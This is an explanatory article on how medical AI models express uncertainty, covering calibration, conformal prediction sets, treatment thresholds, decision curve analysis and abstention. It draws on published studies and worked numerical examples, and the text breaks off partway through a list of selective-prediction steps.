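# How physicians should act on the uncertainty of medical AI, and what evidence is needed before such systems are used in care

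## What does it mean to say that a medical AI model is uncertain?

Medical AI models learn patterns from the records of past patients and use them to make estimates about new ones, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, how likely a patient is to die within a month, or which of several skin conditions appears in a photograph. Most return a single figure or diagnosis, with no indication of how far to trust it. Some also report how uncertain a prediction is, or abstain, meaning that they give no prediction and leave the case to a clinician. For example, a sepsis alarm called COMPOSER can return "indeterminate" in place of a warning. Physicians can act sensibly on such output only if they know what the uncertainty is about, and "uncertain" can mean several things.

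For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a traumatic brain injury, the online prognostic calculator CRASH estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 48% to 69%. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* to argue that models should always report such a range. The 59% describes the patient's risk of a bad outcome, which is close to even, and a perfect model might give the same figure. The range shows how much the estimate might have differed if the developers had happened to collect a different sample of patients.

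The same article describes a patient with a heart attack, for whom a model built from data on only 500 people estimates a 24% risk of death within 30 days. The range around that estimate runs from about 8% to 58%, so the patient's risk may be fairly low or very high. How far a risk is from 50% therefore doesn't show how well supported it is, even though 24% looks like a clearer answer than 59%.

### Where the doubt comes from

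Some uncertainty remains even when a model's probabilities are correct, because patients with the same characteristics can have different outcomes. If a model correctly gives a five-year risk of death of 30%, about 30 of every 100 patients with the same characteristics will die within five years, but nobody can tell whether a particular patient will be among them. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* gives a diagnostic example. In its model, people with an intermediate level of IgE (an antibody involved in allergy) and a normal count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) have a 44% probability of allergic sensitization, because some people with those results are sensitized and others are not. Data from more such people would make the 44% estimate more precise but would not move it towards 0 or 100%. A further blood test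 that distinguished the two groups might move it, so this uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements.

Uncertainty also comes from having too few similar patients in the training data. In the same allergy model, the estimate for people with low IgE and markedly raised eosinophils is based on 36 participants, and it is much less certain than the estimates for neighbouring groups. With rare diseases, there are too few patients of every kind. Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, describe a model that grades tumours of the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, from CT scans. Their hospital had 132 suitable patients from 2010 to 2024 and no way to get more.

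Inputs can also be wrong or missing. Van Daalen and colleagues mention an uncalibrated weighing scale, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* mentions disconnected leads and clipped signals, where the recording cuts off the peaks. Missing values are harder to notice, because developers commonly fill the gap with a typical value from the training data, and the model then computes a risk partly from values that nobody measured in the patient. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, built five models of chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in Vellore, India, and applied them to 97 patients of a Boston hospital. Seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite and swelling of the feet, did not exist in the Boston records, so every Boston patient was assigned the typical values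 from the Vellore data.

That experiment also contained a distribution shift, a difference between the patients or data a model was built on and those it is now used on. In the Vellore data, 62.5% of patients had kidney disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. All five models had perfectly separated patients with the disease from those without it on held-out data (past cases set aside during development for later testing). In Boston they did no better than chance, or barely better. The test was small, run by a single author on a demonstration dataset, and it cannot show whether the missing inputs or the change of population caused the drop in performance, because both occurred together.

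Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome and noise in the measurements. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited or unrepresentative data, and better data could in principle remove it. According to Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, chance in the illness calls for managing a known risk, whereas a gap in the model's data calls for more information, an expert opinion, or no automated decision. Yet most clinical systems combine both kinds into one confidence score. Hekler and Buettner give the example of heatmaps that mark the regions of a scan where confidence is low. A radiologist will naturally assume that a marked region shows difficult anatomy, when often the training data contained too few similar examples.

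### Accuracy and calibration

Judging whether a model's figures can be trusted requires a few standard measures, which can all be defined using one table of 1,000 invented patients. The model has sorted these patients into three levels of risk, and doctors have since established who had the disease.

| Risk given by the model | Patients | Had the disease | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
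| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

Suppose the hospital treats a predicted risk of 20% or more as a positive result, so the model flags 400 patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 120 of 150, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 570 of 850, or 67%. A physician who has a result usually wants to know how likely it is to be right, which the predictive values measure. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 120 of 400, or 30%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 570 of 600, or 95%.

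The predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If this model is used in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease instead of 15%, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its positive predictive value drops from 30% to about 11%.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The invented model is calibrated because 60 of the 300 patients given a 20% probability had the disease, and the other rows match as well. A second model could sort the same patients into the same groups but label them 10%, 40% and 90%. With the cut-off moved to 40%, it would have the same sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as the first. But patients told their risk was 40% would actually have a 20% risk, so decisions based on the number itself could be wrong.

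Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients correctly by risk. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) stress that discrimination can be good where calibration is poor, and the reverse. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although every woman, however ill, would then appear to need no major surgery. Calibration alone is not enough either. A model that gave all 1,000 patients in the table a risk of 15% would match the overall frequency exactly but be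 useless, because it would not distinguish between them.

Poor calibration in new patients is common. Riley and colleagues describe a test of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Women to whom the model gave a 20% risk turned out to have a risk somewhere between 25% and 45%.

### Putting a number on the doubt

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the model's own probability. A typical classifier assigns each possible diagnosis a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1, and the model is uncertain when the highest number is low. These numbers may be inaccurate. Developers can use past cases to rescale them until they match observed frequencies, but the correction may not hold for patients unlike those in the past cases. Eniolade's recalibrated models had an average gap between predicted and observed risk of at most about two percentage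 points on the Indian held-out data, but 68 to 76 points in Boston.

One could instead measure how far a new patient lies from the patients the model was trained on. Van Daalen and colleagues do this for their thymus model, which uses only two features of the CT image, so each patient is a point on a two-dimensional chart and distance is easy to compute. The measure is intuitive, and they recommend showing the result to clinicians as a traffic light. They also show how such a simple measure can fail. In one of their illustrations, it fails to flag an outlier because the patient lies nearer to one group than to the other.

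Disagreement among several models gives a more searching test. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) used data on 40,830 people with heart attacks to build a model that predicted death within 30 days from eight predictors, such as age and blood pressure. The study then drew a new sample of the same size from the same data, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, rebuilt the model, and repeated this 500 times. A patient to whom the original model gave a 20% risk received between 15% and 25% from the rebuilt models. When the study started from a random 500 patients instead, a patient with the same 20% risk received anything from about 0 to 80%. Yet the AUROC was similar for the two original models, at 0.80 with the full data and 0.82 with 500 patients, because a measure that averages over all patients can stay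 stable while individual predictions vary widely.

Developers of neural networks, the kind of model behind most image analysis, usually train a group of about five copies, called an ensemble, from different random starting points. Disagreement among the copies can be used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty that a single score combines. Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that a scan shows cancer. If all four give 50%, the average is 50% and the networks agree that the scan is ambiguous. If two give 0% and two give 100%, the average is again 50%, but each individual estimate leaves no doubt, and the uncertainty comes entirely from the disagreement between networks.

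The standard formula measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. Total uncertainty is 1 both for the four networks that agree on 50% and for the four in conflict, but it is all aleatoric in the first case and all epistemic in the second.

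Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate cleanly in real medical images. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 combinations of methods for estimating the two on CT scans of the lung, MRI scans of tumours behind the nose, and photographs of the retina. Several specialists had outlined the same structures in these images. If the split worked, the aleatoric estimate should track disagreement among the specialists, and the epistemic estimate should pick out unfamiliar images, such as blurred ones or ones from a different camera. For most combinations, each estimate did its own task better than the other estimate did. But the choice of aleatoric method also affected how well the epistemic estimate worked, which would not happen if the two were separate. Ensembles of five models performed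 best overall.

Even then, two weaknesses remain. As networks grow larger, their copies tend to converge on the same answer, so the measured disagreement shrinks. Copies can also make the same mistake. For example, five networks trained at one hospital may well agree about a type of patient that hospital rarely treats. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that current methods are fundamentally incomplete and show that a bias the method does not account for makes the epistemic part look too small and the aleatoric part too large.

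### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their group developed in the 1990s, uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, whether or not the model's own probabilities are right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual method. Suppose a hospital wants a rate of 90% and has 99 calibration patients, who are past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training.

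1. For each of the 99, take the probability that the model gave to the diagnosis the patient really had, and subtract it from 1. A patient whose true diagnosis received 0.85 scores 0.15; one whose true diagnosis received only 0.10 scores 0.90. A high score marks a bad miss.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the cut-off. Its position is the number of calibration patients plus one, times the target: 100 × 0.90 = 90. The cut-off is therefore the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.70.
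4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis that would score 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives pneumonia 0.50, heart failure 0.35 and a clot in the lung 0.15, the set is pneumonia and heart failure.

This works because the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the 99. In 90 of those places the score is at or below the cut-off, so the true diagnosis is in the set.

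The 90% coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, whose prediction sets may be too large or too arbitrary to help, so the guarantee is never evidence of a model's quality. Even decent models can include unlikely classes in their sets. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that sets for images of cervical cells reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones, when compared with the classes that several experts had named.

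Conformal prediction suits medicine least where there are only two possible answers, because a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" gives a clinician no information. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) points out that a system can include the correct answer 90% of the time by giving 80% correct single answers, 10% double answers and 10% wrong single answers, or by giving 90% double answers and 10% wrong single answers. Both systems meet the same guarantee, but only the first is useful, because the second is wrong whenever it gives a single answer.

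### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%. Sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B would still meet the target. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they applied the method to images of seven skin conditions. The sets met the target overall, but they exceeded it for ordinary moles, the most common class, and fell below it for melanoma and every other class. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, a GPT model estimated from the first day's notes whether intensive care patients would die early. Its sets exceeded the 90% target overall but fell notably short for patients who survived.

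For the same reason, the 90% does not apply to an individual patient. Such a percentage is the long-run success rate of the procedure, and, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) states, nobody can give the probability that one specific set contains the true answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) makes the natural mistake of explaining a set containing diseases B and D at a 95% level as meaning that the patient has B or D with 95% probability. A separate cut-off for each diagnosis or patient group does ensure that the rate holds within that group, but every group then needs its own calibration patients.

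The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumour in tissue slides from three clinics, but on slides from two other clinics the prediction sets missed their target rate. They also missed it when only the proportion of tumour images changed. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the rate, but experts had to label those images.

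Four of Eniolade's five kidney models met the 90% target on the Indian held-out data, but in Boston the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 21% to 25% of patients. The sets did not grow larger, so their size gave no warning. One model returned exactly one answer for each of the 97 patients and was right for 23.7% of them. Labelling every patient as diseased would have given the same result, because 23.7% had kidney disease.

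Even with no shift, the rate a hospital achieves depends on which calibration patients it happens to draw. The promised 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 patients it might have drawn. Across those sets, the rate achieved over many new patients follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Two hospitals that follow the same procedure exactly may end up at 87% and 93%, and neither will know this from its calibration data. With 1,000 calibration patients, the achieved rate typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 is enough for most purposes.

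Medical datasets are often far smaller. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues criticized a selling point of conformal prediction, that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. They argue that the theorem is true but that its guarantee is an average over repeated draws of calibration patients, whereas a clinic will calibrate once and then use the system for months. They tested this on images of colon tissue in nine classes, repeatedly calibrating the same model with different small sets of images. The target was for the model's prediction sets to include the correct class 90% of the time. With 10 images per calibration set, 19% of the calibration sets led to a rate below 85%. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images per calibration set.

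With 10 calibration cases, the chance that coverage falls below 85% is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%, whatever the images. A stricter form of the guarantee applies to a single calibration, but Kladny and colleagues found it informative only when the calibration set is very large.

The critique applies to conformal prediction for rare conditions, but not for common ones, where a hospital can find several hundred labelled cases. A hospital with 132 thymus patients could set aside 99 for calibration, but its achieved coverage rate would still vary by 3 percentage points either way, and only 33 patients would be left to train the model.

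## When should a model's uncertainty change the treatment decision?

Physicians rarely need to be certain of a diagnosis before treating a patient. Even a modest probability of disease justifies a safe treatment for a deadly disease, but a physician should be nearly sure before giving a dangerous treatment for a mild one. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula for the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm on average. Whether a model's uncertainty should change a decision depends largely on how the patient's risk compares with that threshold.

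### Harm divided by harm plus benefit

Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. Compared with no treatment, treatment brings a benefit B if the disease is present and only a harm H if it is absent. Treating therefore has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when p = H ÷ (H + B), which is the treatment threshold.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, applies the formula to deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, and counts only short-term deaths. Without treatment, 10% of patients with a clot die. With blood thinners, 2% die, so the benefit is 8 percentage points. Blood thinners also kill 1% of patients who have no clot, so the harm is 1 point. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or 11.1%. If no further test is possible, a physician who puts the probability of a clot at 15% should therefore treat, even though a clot is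 unlikely.

The treatment threshold depends heavily on the ratio of benefit to harm. If a physician knows only that the benefit is between 5 and 15 times the harm, the threshold could be from about 6% to 17%. For patients in that range, Habbema advises giving more weight to considerations other than short-term deaths. The same formula applies to choices between watching and intervening. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) gives the example of women at risk of breast cancer, who may choose between regular mammograms and preventive drugs or surgery.

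A system that reports only the most likely diagnosis omits the probabilities that this calculation needs. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, imagine a patient with chest discomfort. A model assigns probabilities of 52% to acid reflux, 18% to muscular pain, 18% to a heart attack or threatened heart attack, 8% to a clot in the lung, and 4% to a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The three dangerous causes total 30%. Humpherys and Jones multiply each probability by an invented risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, such as 0.1% for reflux and 50% for a torn aorta, and add the results to get a total risk of 5.6%. Of 1,000 such patients, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, 20 of them because of a torn aorta, which the model rated least likely. A physician who saw only "reflux" might assume the patient's risk was 0.1%, the figure for people who have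 reflux.

### When testing beats both treating and waiting

Physicians can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer therefore replaced the single threshold with two. The physician should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above the upper one, and test when it is in between.

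Habbema's example shows how to find the two thresholds. Venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye, settles almost for certain whether there is a clot, but Habbema assumes that it kills 0.2% of patients. Each option can be measured by the avoidable deaths it causes:

- Leaving the patient untreated costs 8 percentage points × p.
- Treating costs 1 point × (1 − p).
- Testing costs 0.2 points, whatever p is.

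Testing is better than leaving the patient untreated when the probability of a clot is above 2.5%, and better than treating immediately when it is below 80%. A patient with a 90% probability of a clot should therefore get blood thinners without being tested first. One in ten such patients has no clot, and needless treatment would kill 1% of those, or 0.1% of the whole group, whereas testing everyone in the group would kill 0.2%.

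Test errors reduce the value of testing. But Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that the 1980 formulas treat every test as a yes-or-no result with fixed error rates. Many tests return a number, and the best cut-off for that number depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan argues that ignoring this leads to too little testing.

### A risk that may be 4% or 20%

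The calculations so far treat p as known, but a model's estimate of p may be uncertain. Suppose that missing a disease causes 9 units of harm and an unneeded treatment causes 1, so the treatment threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A model estimates a patient's risk at 8%, which is an average over two groups that it cannot tell apart. The patient has a 75% chance of being in a group with a 4% risk and a 25% chance of being in a group with a 20% risk.

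| Patient's risk | Probability | Expected loss if untreated | Expected loss if treated | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.75 | 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 | 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 | Do not treat |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 × 9 = 1.80 | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | Treat |
| 8% (average) | | 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 | 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 | Do not treat |

If the physician can learn nothing more, leaving the patient untreated is better, because its expected loss is 0.72, compared with 0.92 for treatment. The possibility that the risk is 20% doesn't change this, because the 8% average already includes it. Each option's expected loss changes in a straight line with the risk, so the loss at the average risk equals the average of the losses. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) use Pauker and Kassirer's argument to derive the general rule that physicians should treat when the mean of the possible risks reaches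 the threshold.

Suppose a blood test could reveal which group the patient belongs to. The physician would leave the patient untreated at 4%, for a loss of 0.36, and treat at 20%, for a loss of 0.80. The expected loss would be 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.47. The test reduces the loss from 0.72 to 0.47, so it is worth doing if its expense, risk and delay together add less than 0.25 units. The same model output therefore supports leaving the patient untreated when nothing more can be learned, and testing first when such a test is available. Physicians can value waiting a day to see how the illness develops, or asking a specialist, in the same way.

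More information about a patient's risk is useful only if it could change the treatment decision. If the risk could be 7% or 9% and the physician would not treat at either level, a test to tell them apart would have no value. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes this point about statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that doctors typically prescribe at a ten-year heart disease risk of 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because all of it favours treatment, whereas the narrower interval from 5% to 30% may not be, because it includes the threshold. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), networks retrained 100 times on heart attack data gave widely varying risk estimates for the patients at highest risk. This variation need not change decisions if it occurs far from the treatment threshold.

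It also matters who could obtain the missing information. A physician can order a blood test, but if the doubt comes from a small training dataset, only the developers can reduce it, by collecting data from more patients. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how much clinical benefit is lost because a model was developed on a limited sample. A test that shows whether the patient has the disease is worth more than either the blood test or the additional data. In the example, it would remove the whole loss of 0.72, because the physician would treat only patients who had the disease.

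A common way to flag doubtful cases is to pick those with a probability near 50%, but this ignores how much harm each kind of error does. With the losses above, the better choice has an expected loss of 0.50 at a risk of 50%, where the physician treats, and 0.90 at a risk of 10%, where the options are equally good. More information is therefore most valuable around 10%. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tested this idea on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, from pulse signals like those that wearable devices record. In Bench's simplified model of losses, the treatment threshold fell from 38% to 22% as the yearly risk of stroke after a missed case rose from 2.5% to 5.5%. Setting aside the recordings with the highest expected loss generally worked better than setting aside those nearest 50% when the two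 errors had very unequal losses and the system kept most recordings. The advantage varied when Bench added noise to the signals, which also made the model's probabilities less reliable.

### The average has to be the right one

Most models compute a risk from a single set of best-fitting values, which isn't the same as averaging the risk over all the values that the data allow. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, which would lead him to have the biopsy, but the mean of his uncertainty distribution is 4.7%, so he should not have one.

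Little depends on this particular change. A threshold of 5% means that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. Measured in unneeded biopsies, the expected loss at a risk of 4.7% is 0.95 with a biopsy and 0.89 without. Near a threshold the options are always almost equally good, so a small error there is cheap for one patient. Across many patients it adds up. In simulations, Sadatsafavi and Riley found that with small and medium samples, using the mean improved decisions as much as a noticeably larger dataset would have. With the usual type of regression model, averaging pulls extreme risks towards 50%, which counteracts the overconfidence of models built on few patients. (In the biopsy example the estimate moved the other way. Riley and colleagues obtained that distribution by rebuilding the model on resampled data.)

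### Net benefit and decision curves

Researchers can also use the threshold to judge a whole model. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which compares the decisions a model leads to with treating everyone and treating no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) likens this to calculating a trader's profit, where the income is sick patients the model correctly flags, the expenditure is healthy patients it flags by mistake, and the threshold sets the exchange rate between them. At a threshold of 10%, missing a cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, so nine unneeded biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

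Net benefit is (true positives − false positives × threshold odds) ÷ number of patients. The threshold odds are the threshold divided by one minus the threshold, which is 1/9 at 10% and 1/4 at 20%. Of the 1,000 invented patients in the previous section, 150 had the disease. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags 120 patients with the disease and 280 without it. Its net benefit is (120 − 280 × 1/4) ÷ 1,000 = 0.050, equivalent to finding 50 sick patients per 1,000 without treating anyone unnecessarily.

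| Treatment threshold | Treat everyone | Follow the model | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.063 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.214 | 0.043 | 0 |

A decision curve is a graph of these columns against the threshold. At a 3% threshold the model changes no decisions, because even the lowest risk it predicts, 5%, is above the threshold and everyone is treated. At 10% its net benefit is 0.033 higher than that of treating everyone, equivalent to sparing 30 of every 100 patients an unneeded treatment without missing any disease. Which row applies depends on how the physician and the patient weigh unneeded treatment against missed disease, and the model's predictions don't help with that judgement.

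Poor calibration also lowers net benefit. The miscalibrated model from the previous section, which predicts 10%, 40% and 90% for the same three groups, would flag everyone at a threshold of 10%, and its net benefit would fall to 0.056. At a threshold of 30%, it would flag 400 patients instead of 100, and its net benefit would be 0, the same as treating no one.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer risk in men with raised PSA, a protein used to screen for the disease. The AUROC was 0.67 for one model and 0.61 for the other, but the model with the higher AUROC was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear whether to use either. The decision curve showed that using either model was no better than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would require a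 risk that high before accepting a biopsy.

### Should physicians see the range around a patient's risk?

Statisticians disagree about whether a model should show an interval around one person's risk. Riley and colleagues argue that it should, because the interval measures how strong the evidence for a decision is, though it doesn't determine which treatment to choose. If 60% of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies below the decision threshold and 40% above it, the physician may want more information before acting. They cite a model that predicts emergency care after chemotherapy. Its developers identified patients whose intervals overlapped a 20% risk threshold and suggested gathering more information on them. They also found that estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for others, a difference that single risk estimates would not have shown.

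Patients may also want to know how uncertain an estimate is. One member of a group for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, heard a consultant give a 70% chance of survival and later wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person wrote that a range might have changed the treatment. But Riley and colleagues advise against giving every patient a range by default, because a 30% risk is already hard to understand and explaining its uncertainty may cause anxiety or reduce trust.

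The case against giving weight to intervals comes from decision theory. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues imagine a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. Past data suggest a 70% chance of arriving in time on one and 67% on the other, a difference far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because suspending judgement is not an option. They make this argument about choosing between models and default policies, but it applies equally to choosing a treatment for one patient. In their example, a model tested on 600 men has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.1574 for a biopsy of every man, which amounts to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men. A hospital that insisted on a statistically significant difference would need a study several times larger, and men would go on having avoidable biopsies in the meantime.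 At a threshold of 5%, even 250,000 patients would probably not be enough.

The two camps partly agree. Vickers and his co-authors say that uncertainty should guide further research, and Riley and colleagues quote them with approval. Riley is also an author of the proof that decisions should be based on the mean risk. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) treats a decision as ambiguous when the patient's risk interval spans the treatment threshold. If a physician must decide now, the mean risk still favours one option, and the ambiguity is a reason to look for more information if any is available.

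A physician who sees "8%, range 4% to 20%" may treat the patient to be safe. In the example above, that raises the expected loss from 0.72 to 0.92. The threshold is already lowered to 10% because missing the disease is serious, so acting on the top of the range counts that seriousness twice. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) nevertheless proposes using the upper limit of the interval instead of the estimate for risk-averse medical decisions. This rule would lead to the most treatment for patients whose risk estimates are most uncertain, whatever their average risk.

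A better objection to averaging is that nobody may know the weights. The calculation used probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the two possible risks, and these may be guesses for a patient unlike those in the training data. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) studies decisions in terms of regret, the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in hindsight. Treating would lose 0.60 units more than necessary if the risk were 4%, and not treating would lose 1.00 more than necessary if it were 20%. A physician who had no idea which risk was more likely and wanted to limit the worst regret would therefore treat. When the weights are credible, averaging is the better policy, and over 100 such patients it would lose 72 units instead of 92.

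In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much a patient's estimated risk depends on choices in building the model that uncertainty intervals don't normally cover. They used 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant for the same 100 patients. They built these models in 594 ways, varying the type of model, the definitions of measurements, the treatment of missing values and the hospital that supplied the data, and repeated each way on 100 random samples.

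When only the sample varied, the range containing 95% of a patient's estimates averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, it still averaged 39 points with 10,000 patients, and for one patient it was 99 points. At a threshold of 10% for specialist surgery, an average of 11% of the models gave a different decision from the majority for a patient. Yet the average AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93. The larger datasets were synthetic, generated from 1,022 real patients' records, and the size of the range depends on which 594 variations the researchers chose to include. Similar problems appear in ordinary practice. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimated that 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on which model their doctors used.

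Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a model can still be worth using if it improves results across the population. A model's estimate describes a group of similar patients, and decisions based on correct group estimates benefit patients on average. Another model may group the same patients differently and provide as much benefit overall, yet recommend the opposite for one of them. This is a reason to let a model inform a decision without dictating it, as they recommend. It also weakens the case for the intervals developers usually compute, because a range of 4 points that reflects only sampling would falsely reassure physicians if the full range is nearer 39.

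Alternatively, *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025) proposes reporting the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of similar patients the estimate is based on. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could abstain when this number is below 10, though it too reflects only sampling uncertainty.

### Why a set of diagnoses does not choose a treatment

The previous section described a conformal prediction set containing pneumonia, with a probability of 50%, and heart failure, with 35%. The set does not rank the two diagnoses or show how much harm a wrong treatment would do. It also excludes a clot in the lung, to which the model gave a probability of 15%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, and the treatment threshold for a clot in the lung were near the 11% that Habbema calculated for a clot in the leg, that 15% would be reason enough to test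 or treat.

Suppose that only pneumonia and heart failure are possible, that leaving either one untreated causes a loss of 5 units, and that giving both treatments causes a loss of 2 units from side effects. If each diagnosis has a probability of 50%, treating only one has an expected loss of 2.5, so giving both treatments is better. If the probability is 65% for pneumonia and 35% for heart failure, treating only pneumonia has an expected loss of 1.75 and is the best choice. The prediction set contains both diagnoses in each case, because both probabilities exceed the 30% cut-off.

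*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is undefined. A physician can base a decision directly on a calibrated probability, but has to invent a strategy for choosing among the members of a set. The paper cites a result that sets are ideal for one kind of decision maker, who wants the best possible outcome in the worst case. If a set contained pneumonia and one other diagnosis, that person would always give both treatments, even when pneumonia was much more likely. Sets can still remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis that recent cases had pushed out of mind, and they avoid the need for calibrated probabilities for many diagnoses at once, which require a great deal of data.

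*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) proposes prediction sets that take into account the decisions they lead to. The user assigns a loss to each possible set, for example a high loss for mixing benign and malignant diagnoses, which call for different actions. One version of the method adds a penalty for high-loss diagnoses to the score that decides which ones enter the set. The developers tune the penalty on one group of past cases and compute the cut-off on a separate group, so the set still contains the right answer at the chosen rate. Another version searches directly for the set with the lowest loss that meets the rate.

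Cortes-Gomez and colleagues give the example of a photograph of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The standard method returned nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant. Their method returned five, all malignant, and the doctor's next step would be much the same for each. Across several datasets, their method's sets scored lower, in some cases by 60 to 75%, on a measure of how poorly the diagnoses in a set fit together. They did not test whether doctors chose better treatments with these sets, and a set of five malignant diagnoses can still be wrong for a patient whose lesion is benign.

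## How does a system decide which cases to hand to a physician?

With a treatment threshold and a probability of disease, a physician can decide what to do for one patient. A hospital that runs a model on thousands of patients also needs a rule for deciding which of the model's answers go straight into care and which cases a physician examines. The simplest rule is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence reaches a set level and otherwise abstains. More complex rules also estimate how well the physician would do.

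### Score each case and set a cut-off

Selective prediction works with almost any classifier and takes four steps.

1. Give every case a confidence score. The usual score is the highest probability that the model assigns to any diagnosis, but agreement within an ensemble can serve as well.
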